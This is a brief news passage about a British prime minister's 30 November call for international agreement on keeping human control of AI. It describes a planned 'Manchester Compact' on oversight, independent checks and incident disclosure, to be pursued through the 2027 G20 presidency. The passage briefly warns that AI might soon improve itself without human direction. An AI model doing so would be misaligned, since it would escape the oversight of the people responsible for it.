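Also on 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. China belongs to the G20, so Burnham's proposal is broader than an alliance of democracies. He will also need the support of Trump, who had spoken against global regulation eleven days earlier in Shenzhen.
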